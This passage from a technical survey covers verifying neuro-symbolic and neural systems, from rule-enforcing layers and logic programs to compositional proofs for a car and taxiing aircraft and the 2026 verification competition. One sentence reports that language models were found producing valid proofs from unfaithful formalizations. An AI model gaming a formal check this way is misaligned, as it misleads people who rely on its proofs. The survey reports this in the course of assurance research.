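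Training reduces the loss over many examples, but nothing prevents the finished network from giving the same pair of scores to a new image. In the road experiments, the best version of the penalty made almost every network slightly more accurate, but Giunchiglia and colleagues found no significant reduction in the number of predictions that broke a rule.

Researchers are trying to tie the loss more closely to the specification. According to *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), for such a loss to be reliable, a low value must guarantee that the network satisfies the specification. The experiments in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) combine training with a search for inputs that violate the specification, then use a verifier to check the trained network against the same formula. Training makes the verifier more likely to succeed,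 but any guarantee comes from the verifier.

### A layer that enforces the rules

Another option is to correct the network's outputs before anything else uses them. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) describes a final layer that does this for rules of the form "A implies B". The layer leaves A's score unchanged and replaces B's score with the larger of the two. In the car, "stop sign ahead" stays at 0.9 and "brake" rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

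The new score for "brake" is max(b, s), which is never less than s, so whenever "stop sign ahead" passes the threshold for a positive answer, "brake" passes it too. This proof holds for every image and every possible set of weights, so it doesn't require analysing the network.

The rule doesn't determine which score should change. The layer could equally replace the score of "stop sign ahead" with the smaller of the two, and the outputs would again satisfy the rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

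| Case | "Stop sign ahead" | "Brake" | Rule satisfied | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present, no layer | 0.9 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Sign present, layer raises "brake" | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Sign present, layer lowers "stop sign ahead" | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Sign present but missed, layer raises "brake" | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the layer has nothing to correct, because a rule that starts "if there is a stop sign" is satisfied when the system reports no stop sign.

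A high rate of rule satisfaction can be misleading. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which one method always satisfied a rule against answering "9" for certain rotated images. It did so by spreading its probability over all the other digits, without learning which digit the images showed.

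The layer also affects what the network learns. Suppose a training image shows a red light and no stop sign, so the network should output "brake" but not "stop sign ahead". The network scores the sign at 0.3 and braking at 0.1, and the layer raises "brake" to 0.3. An ordinary loss rewards a higher final score for "brake". Since that score now comes from the sign, the net effect is to raise the score for "stop sign ahead", even though the image has no sign. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that training raises "brake" directly and lowers the score for the sign. A proof about the layer doesn't establish that learned symbols keep their intended meanings, which is a larger problem.

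Some layers work with whole combinations of outputs. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes one that gives zero probability to any combination that breaks a rule. If the car's two scores are independent probabilities, "stop sign but no braking" starts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The layer removes that combination and rescales the remaining 0.46 to total 1. The probability of "brake" rises to about 0.87, while that of "stop sign ahead" falls to about 0.78. The second falls because the network's low probability for braking now counts as evidence against the sign.

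Methods that enforce rules exactly have tended to become too slow as the number of outputs grows. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids this by handling the outputs in a fixed order and giving each one the highest-scoring value that the rules still allow. It first works out the rules needed at each stage so that it never reaches a dead end. When asked to find a path across a 30-by-30 map, it always produced a valid one, while approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time. Only 66% of its Sudoku boards were correct, even though it guarantees that every board obeys the rules it is given.

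A network's outputs can also satisfy rules without any enforcement. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) trained a model that predicts its outputs one after another and is never given the rules. It broke them in about 1% of cases on one group of tasks and in none on another, and it was more accurate than the models with enforced rules. This is still only test evidence, and even a run of trials without a failure can't rule out later violations. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest permitted one.

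### A network that feeds a program

In the designs above, the network proposes whether to brake. It could instead output only symbols, from which a program computes the action. In DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, a network assigns probabilities to basic facts, and a logic program uses them to calculate the probability of a conclusion. Developers can train the network from the conclusions alone, for example by giving it pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum.

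This design allows chains of reasoning longer than a single rule, and each step can have a proof. Suppose a planner receives the distance to a stop sign and decides when to brake. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 14 metres to stop. If the network estimates that the sign is 30 metres away, the planner can let the car continue for 12 metres and still have 18 left. An engineer can prove that the planner always leaves enough room to stop if the distance it receives is correct. But if the sign is really 20 metres away, the car starts braking with 8 metres left and overshoots, even though the proof is still valid.

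The difficulty largely disappears when the symbols don't have to describe a physical scene. Chiatti and colleagues give AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as an example of strong assurance. A neural network suggests steps, and the proof assistant Lean checks them, so a bad suggestion cannot lead to an invalid proof. This works because the statement to be proved is already a formal object. The car has to get its facts from a camera, and combining a proof about its planner with an argument about its network requires separate techniques.

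### A language model that writes the formulas

A language model can translate a question written in ordinary sentences into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from formulas, produces the answer. The reasoning is as dependable as the solver, but the translation is less dependable. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes formulas that fail to run from formulas that run but mean the wrong thing. The second kind of error is more dangerous because nothing signals it.

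A model translating "A car must brake if there is a stop sign ahead" into a formula might reverse it and write "if the car must brake, there is a stop sign ahead." If the solver were then asked whether a car approaching a stop sign must brake, it would report that this does not follow. That is correct for the formula, but the original sentence does imply that the car must brake.

Legal texts add the problem of unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often judged that a conclusion followed from a contract when the solver returned it as undecided, because the formulas left out a necessary assumption. This strictness is useful, but someone still has to decide which assumptions the contract really contains. The paper identifies translation as the main bottleneck. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) also found models producing valid proofs from unfaithful translations,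 though its main analyses rest on only a few dozen cases.

One remedy is to check the translation separately. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to turn a grammatical analysis of the sentence into reference formulas, then uses a solver to test whether the language model's formula is equivalent. This would catch the reversed rule if the reference formula were correct, so the grammatical analysis becomes part of the trusted base.

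Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, divide the tasks of AI agents that call software tools into small steps. Ordinary code performs some steps and small language models perform others, and each step has a contract that the system checks as it runs. Removing the checks but keeping the steps erased most of the gain in accuracy. Bhat and colleagues claim guarantees only for properties that code can check completely, and rely on measured performance for the rest. For example, the system can check that a file name the model extracted appears in the user's request, but not that it is the file the user wanted.

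## How a neural part and a symbolic part are verified together

The car's rules and its network need different kinds of proof. A logic program can check a set of rules against every combination of labels, while a network verifier works with ranges of numbers. Neither proof alone covers the whole system, because the rules take their facts from the network. Researchers have tried turning the rules into arithmetic that a network verifier can handle, putting a second network into the specification, translating one specification for several tools, and proving each part separately under a contract.

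### Turning the rules into arithmetic

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study a car with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One outputs the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. The other divides its probability between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to either brake or accelerate, but not both. The researchers ask whether a small change to the image could make the system break rules it satisfied before the change.

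Adding up the probability of every combination that the rules allow, as in the earlier example of a stop sign or a red light, takes about twice as long with each new symbol. Researchers therefore compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications that gives the same total. For these two rules the circuit is:

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

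The rules hold if the car brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car in front. If the networks assign probabilities of 0.7 to braking, 0.3 to accelerating, 0.6 to a red light and 0.8 to a car in front, then the probability that the rules hold is p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Compiling a large set of rules can take a very long time, but engineers need to do it only once.

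Existing network verifiers can handle these operations, so Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the end of the two networks and run one of these verifiers on the combined system. The verifier uses bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over a set of inputs. Here the set is every image within a distance ε of a given one. In the simplest version, each quantity has a lower and an upper limit, and each operation turns the limits on its inputs into limits on its result. If the lower limit on p is above 0.5, the system counts as satisfying the rules for every image in the set.

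Suppose that, over such a set, the probability of "stop sign ahead" lies between 0.92 and 0.97 and that of "wet road" between 0.10 and 0.30. The car should brake early if both are true, so the circuit computes the probability of both by multiplying the two probabilities, assuming independence. The result lies between 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.092 and 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.291.

Independence is an assumption of the model, and the verifier doesn't check it. If the two symbols could depend on each other in any way, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30. The interval from 0.092 to 0.291 is therefore correct for the circuit, but the true probability on the road might fall outside it.

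The intervals can also be wider than necessary, for the same reason as in the x − x example. Let p be the probability of the stop sign, which lies between 0.92 and 0.97, so 1 − p lies between 0.03 and 0.08. A verifier that adds the two intervals computes a range of 0.95 to 1.05 for p + (1 − p), although the sum is always 1.

Finding exact limits on the circuit's output takes a lot of computation. The output changes linearly when only one input changes, so its highest and lowest values occur when every input is at one end of its range. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ such combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact limits is NP-hard even after compilation, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Exact limits for the circuit could still be too loose for the whole system, because there may be no single image that puts all the network's outputs at those ends at once.

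Their first experiment measures the effect of this looseness. A network reads between two and six handwritten digits, and a circuit calculates the probability of each possible sum. The experiment compares using intervals for both parts with a hybrid method that uses intervals for the network and an exact optimiser for the circuit. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, both methods proved for 90.6% of the two-digit cases that the answer could not change. For five digits, the interval method proved this for 76.7% of cases and the hybrid for 78.3%.

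The difference in speed was much larger. When the allowed change was 0.01, the hybrid did not finish any five-digit case in 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 parallel threads. The interval method completed every experiment on one thread. Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check only the digit-reading network, not the sums. So on this task the interval method gave up very little and made the larger cases feasible.

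The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R street videos in which the vehicle obeyed the two rules. The networks each had six layers and were correct on 97.2% and 96.3% of their test images. Each verification took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Test frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
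| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a camera with 256 brightness levels records them in steps of about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of one step, so the proofs would cover hardly any other image the camera could record. The 0% means that the verifier could not rule out the car breaking the rules, not that the car would break them. The hybrid method did about equally badly here, so most of the looseness comes from the networks rather than the circuit. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks to be easier to verify would help substantially.

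Another limitation, which a larger ε would not fix, is that the circuit only checks whether the two networks agree with each other. Suppose both miss a red light. The first assigns a probability of 0.05 each to a red light and a car in front, and the second assigns 0.95 to accelerating and 0.05 to braking. Then p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.91, and the system counts as obeying the rules even though the car drives through the red light.

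### A second network in the specification

To prove that the car brakes for real stop signs, the specification has to refer to what is in the image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, accept that nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, and use a second network as the definition. They call it a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a specification network trained only to recognise stop signs, the property is:

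for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier such as Marabou encodes both networks as constraints on the same unknown image. It then adds the negation of the property, that g outputs "yes" and f outputs an action other than decelerate, and searches for an image that satisfies all the constraints. Any such image is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for all possible images, not just those close to one photograph.

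Most possible images are meaningless noise, so a property that covers all of them can fail for reasons that don't matter on the road. Xie and colleagues therefore add another network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce images like those in its training data and does badly on unfamiliar ones. They then apply the property only to images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. In a test with handwritten digits, counterexamples found without the autoencoder looked like random noise, while those found with it looked like digits, from which an engineer can learn much more.

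They ran 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property was that if the specification network recognises a certain class, the main network gives the same answer. The others concerned confidence on realistic images and whether two networks compute nearly the same function. On the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every task except one, which ran out of time. On the traffic signs, it found counterexamples to two of the properties and proved for every network the one about recognising a class.

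Those proofs were probably vacuous. The traffic-sign images had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues believe that the specification network, g, did not detect its class at all. If g never outputs "yes", the property holds whatever f does. An engineer could catch this by first running g on photographs of real signs. The experiments still served their purpose of showing that existing verifiers can handle properties involving several networks, but the networks were very small, and the largest had three hidden layers of 35 units.

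With a working specification network, the proof would say that the car decelerates whenever g detects a stop sign. What this means for a passenger depends on how g errs:

- If g misses a faded sign, the property requires nothing, and the car may drive through it with the proof intact.
- If g mistakes a red advertisement for a sign, the property requires the car to slow down for the advertisement. The verifier may then reject a car that correctly ignores it.

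If the specification network g misses 1 sign in 1,000, the proof does not cover braking at those signs. Finding that miss rate requires testing g, so the proof moves part of the testing from the driving network to g.

This could be worthwhile if many manufacturers used the same g. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators might supply reference networks, or that companies might share them in public repositories. A developer can also train its own g, preferably with different data and a different design from f, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. But if g is the better detector, it is unclear why the car shouldn't use it. A rule that brakes whenever g outputs "yes" would satisfy the property without any analysis of f. Verification helps mainly when g is too slow or awkward to run on the road, but current verifiers need g to be small.

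### One specification for training, verification and proof

When the network's inputs are measurements rather than images, engineers can write the specification directly. But people state requirements in metres and seconds, while networks usually receive numbers scaled to a range such as 0 to 1. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Proof assistants work well for proving properties of a car's motion in metres but can't handle large networks, so engineers check the network with a separate verifier, which has no information about what the inputs represent. Someone then has to show that the two proofs are about the same property.

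Daggitt and colleagues split the task into three statements. Let s be the program that uses the network f, e the function that scales the inputs, and u the function that converts the output back into ordinary units.

1. For every controller h: if h satisfies Φ, then the whole system s(h) satisfies Ψ.
2. For every network g: if g satisfies Ξ, then u ∘ g ∘ e satisfies Φ.
3. The actual network f satisfies Ξ.

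Ψ is the requirement for the whole system, Φ is the requirement for the controller in ordinary units, and Ξ is the controller's requirement in the scaled numbers the network uses. The function u ∘ g ∘ e scales the inputs, runs the network and converts the result. Together, the three statements prove that the system containing f satisfies Ψ.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and a slightly inaccurate position sensor. Ψ says that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. Φ is the following requirement:

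if x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

If the car kept moving sideways at the same rate, its next reading would be 2x − y, so c + 2x − y is its predicted position after steering. Sensor errors can make this prediction wrong by up to 0.75 metres, because x counts twice and y once. A change in the wind can add another 1 metre of error. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road, and its next reading is within 3.25 metres. The same argument then applies to every later step. Daggitt and colleagues do this induction in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean and Rocq.

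The network receives positions from −4 to 4 metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a reading of 3.25 becomes (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625. With x′ and y′ as the scaled readings, the upper limit in Φ becomes 16x′ − 8y′ + c < 5.25. An engineer converting these by hand could easily make a mistake, and Marabou would then prove a different property from the one the Agda proof relies on.

Vehicle is a language and compiler that makes the conversions automatically. The engineer writes Φ once, in metres, together with the scaling function, and the compiler produces three versions:

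- For training, it produces a loss function that penalises the network for violating Φ. As with other losses built from rules, this improves the chances of success without guaranteeing it.
- For the network verifier, it produces a pair of queries asking Marabou for inputs that break the lower or the upper limit. If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution, the network satisfies Φ. Otherwise Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres.
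- For the proof assistant, it writes Φ as Agda code that the proof about the road can use.

Agda queries Vehicle to find out whether the verification succeeded, and never examines the network itself. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred units, whereas specialised verifiers have handled networks with millions. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so if someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

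The trusted base therefore includes Marabou and Vehicle as well as Agda. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve the meaning of the specification, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. They also assume the network computes with exact real numbers, although the car's computer rounds. They plan to have the verifiers produce certificates that a proof assistant could check, which would remove the need to trust Marabou's search.

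The method is also limited because Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so even "always leave enough room to stop" would need an approximation if the speed can vary. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle does not readily apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for correctness. Their network receives two numbers from a sensor, which the proof assumes are accurate to within 0.25 metres. They call the scenario a toy, but believe theirs is the first complete proof of a neuro-symbolic program to combine an automatic verifier with a proof assistant in this modular way.

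### Proving the controller safe under a contract

The same kind of assumption can stand in for a camera and its network. Suppose the car's network estimates the distance to a stop sign, and its contract is that the estimate is never more than 5 metres too long. A planner that starts braking fully by the time the estimate reaches 19 metres then has at least 14 metres left, which is enough to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. This proof does not involve pixels or network weights, but someone must establish the 5-metre bound separately.

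*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a version of this idea called a perception contract, which is a simple description of what the perception system might output in each situation. The contract must meet two conditions. It must include every output the real system could produce in at least part of the environment, and the car must stay within its safe states when the contract replaces the real system. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. Engineers can prove the second condition, but they check the first only by comparing the contract with recorded inputs and outputs, so the claim that the car never leaves its lane is only partly proved.

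An engineer could guess a bound such as 5 metres and hope that the controller tolerates it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate what the controller can tolerate. Their case study is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses those estimates to steer. The method works on a simplified model with a finite number of states:

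1. It checks that the controller would keep the aircraft safe if every estimate were correct. This finds faults that have nothing to do with the network.
2. It marks the states in which the aircraft has broken the safety requirement, for example by leaving the taxiway.
3. It works backwards and marks every state from which the aircraft could reach one of these whatever the network reports.
4. It removes the estimates that would lead into a marked state. Whatever sequences of estimates are left are the ones the network is allowed to produce.

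The result is the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety in the model, so any network that violates it can lead to an error there. A network can satisfy the assumption without accurate estimates. For example, confusing an aircraft slightly left of the line with one far left does no harm if the controller turns right in both cases.

Completing the proof would require showing that TaxiNet and its camera satisfy this assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues say this is infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption as a requirement for training and testing, and checking it with a monitor while the aircraft moves. A monitor usually has access only to the estimates, not the true position, so it has to be stricter and will sometimes raise an alarm when the aircraft is safe.

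### Measuring the network's errors

If a network breaks its contract even occasionally, the contract alone says nothing about how likely an accident is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replace TaxiNet and the camera with a table of error probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it reported each answer. Their results for the aircraft's heading were:

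| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws the network's output at random according to the table, the controller picks a command and the aircraft moves. PRISM, a program that analyses such random processes, then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation covers every sequence of errors, and for 30 steps it takes less than a tenth of a second. The amount of computation depends on the size of the table, not the network, so the method would also work for a far larger network.

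They also tested a guard that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany mistakes. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after too many failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. The network's heading was correct for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. The calculated probability of an accident also fell.

The calculation is exact, but the numbers in the table are estimates. The network classified none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left as "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to carry this kind of uncertainty through the calculation using confidence intervals, but could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. They also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data.

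The model also treats errors as independent of each other, which can be too optimistic. Suppose the car's network misses a stop sign in 1 image out of 10. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five images in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if low sun causes the misses and stays in view for all five images, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. The results also assume that the test images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter, and will remain so.

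### Separate models for different conditions

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and found that it estimated the heading correctly 91% of the time in bright light and 54% in the dark. They made a separate error table for each condition and calculated what would happen over two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9.

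| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The system does fairly well by day but fails more than half the time at night. A developer who saw only the last row would miss this because averaging hides the dangerous condition, as it did when one model combined dry roads with ice.

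Watson and colleagues analyse each stretch once and then combine the results. For every starting state, they calculate the probability of an error during the stretch and the probability of ending in each of the other states. An error over two stretches happens either in the first or, if the aircraft gets through the first without one, in the second, so they can calculate the combined probability by matrix multiplication. Building these summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds, and analysing longer sequences then took almost no extra time.

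In practice, nobody knows in advance when it will get dark. For that case they prove a rule that works for any order of conditions. Suppose there is a requirement on the starting state such that every kind of stretch that begins by meeting it has an error probability of at most ε, and leaves the aircraft meeting it again if no error occurs. Then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most:

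1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches alone, ε can be set to 0.01, and the limit is about 10% after ten stretches. For bright and dark stretches in any order, ε was set to 0.306, and the limit is already 84% after five. The rule is sound, but it can't give a useful guarantee with a perception system this poor.

Watson and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The calculated probability of an error was zero over four straight segments, at most 6.9% over four right turns, and at most 33.8% over four left turns. They also proved that, given a suitable start, an error would never happen on straight track of any length. The proof holds only in their model, which divides the track into a coarse grid and takes its error table from simulated scans. They warn against taking the absolute error probabilities too seriously, but an engineer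 could still conclude from the comparison that left turns need work first.

The two lighting conditions are a simplification, since dusk is neither bright nor dark. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes of this kind to future work. Someone also has to think of each condition and collect images of it. A table for rain, for example, requires images of the taxiway in the rain.

### What has to match between the parts

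Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite this scenario-based work, along with perception contracts and specification networks, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for cars, drones and robots. They argue that a proof about one component is useful for the whole system only if someone has justified the proof's assumptions. They add that contracts are not enough, because the components must also agree on what the information passed between them means. An output such as "pedestrian" should come with its position, how long it remains valid, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which the network is reliable. The network should also be able to output "unknown".

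The combined system can fail even if the proofs for both parts are correct, because the parts may interpret a shared value differently. Suppose the network measures the distance to the stop line from the camera, but the planner treats it as the distance from the front bumper, which is 2 metres further forward. The network meets its contract and the planner leaves exactly the 14 metres its proof requires, but the car stops with its bumper 2 metres past the line. A check of the data format would not detect the mismatch, because both parts treat the value as a number of metres.

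Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify every such conversion, including the step that turns a network's output into the objects and relations that the rules use. They expect this to make updates easier. If a new network meets the same contract and its outputs keep the same meaning, the proof about the planner still applies, and the engineers would need new evidence only for the network. When the network's input is a camera image, most of that evidence would again have to come from measurements.

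## The case for verifying the neural network itself, and the limits it has met

If engineers could prove something useful about the network that reads the camera image, they could rely less on measurement. Some researchers think this is possible without first redesigning AI around symbols. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function built from simple arithmetic, and the car's computer stores every weight, so a program can analyse the function even if nobody understands how it recognises a stop sign. The analysis can take a lot of computation, but Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that engineers need to repeat it only when the model changes.

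An early success for neural network verification was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write specifications directly. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

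### A small network worked by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The specification is that y is never negative. Verifiers have several ways of trying to prove this.

One approach is constraint solving, as in Marabou. The verifier searches for inputs that satisfy both the network's constraints and the negation of the specification, here y < 0. Because "max" is not linear, a common encoding gives h2 a switch. When the switch is on, h2 = x1 − x2 and x1 ≥ x2. When it is off, h2 = 0 and x1 ≤ x2. Once every switch is set, only linear constraints remain, and standard software solves those quickly.

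Bound propagation avoids the search. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges puts y between −1 and 2, which does not prove the property. This range is too wide because the subtraction treats h1 and h2 as independent. For y to equal −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 as well.

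Leading verifiers keep some of it by bounding each unit with a linear formula. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The graph of h2 bends, but a straight line can bound it from above, giving h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting gives y ≥ (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2, which is never less than −0.5, a tighter bound than −1 but still not enough.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem at the bend:

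- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so the property is proved. The formulas matter as well as the split, because plain intervals would still put y between −1 and 2 when x1 ≥ x2.

On a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. The method is complete for networks built from these units, because the remaining problem is linear once the verifier has fixed every unit on one side of its bend.

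### How the cases multiply

The unit h1 needed no split because its total cannot be negative. Any unit whose total could have either sign may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and thirty give up to about a billion. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could have either sign, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Good bounds rule out nearly all of these cases early. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the first ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

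But no known method is fast on every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a network of these max(0, ·) units, known as ReLU units, satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier has to solve this problem because the constraints describe a counterexample. NP-complete means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check quickly, and that the problem is as hard as any other with that feature. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

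The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out fractions, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities 0 solves the puzzle, so a verifier that could check every network quickly could also settle every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

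The theorem concerns the worst case, and practical cases can be much easier. The competition included 100 networks encoding random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each question combined a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier could settle it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 questions (94%), 1,982 of them with proofs.

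Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and propagated linear bounds but never split a problem into cases. It settled 1,551 questions but produced only 544 proofs. These totals make splitting look somewhat more valuable than it is, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed questions that bound propagation alone could settle.

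The winner's results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability over a region of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
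| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, in some cases for one pixel only | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves few units undecided.

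The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the car. These networks correctly classified between 82% and 96% of German road signs in ordinary tests, yet no verifier proved local robustness for any of the images. For most, the winning verifier found a slightly altered image that the network labelled differently. These counterexamples disprove robustness for those images, which is useful to know before a car goes on sale.

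The people who proposed the benchmarks chose networks that verifiers could plausibly handle, and then often picked the harder questions about them, so the 94% does not estimate the chance of success on a network from industry.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for a claimed proof. It accepts the claim unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94, a count that includes missing counterexamples. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so false proofs would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect results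 on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### From small networks to language models

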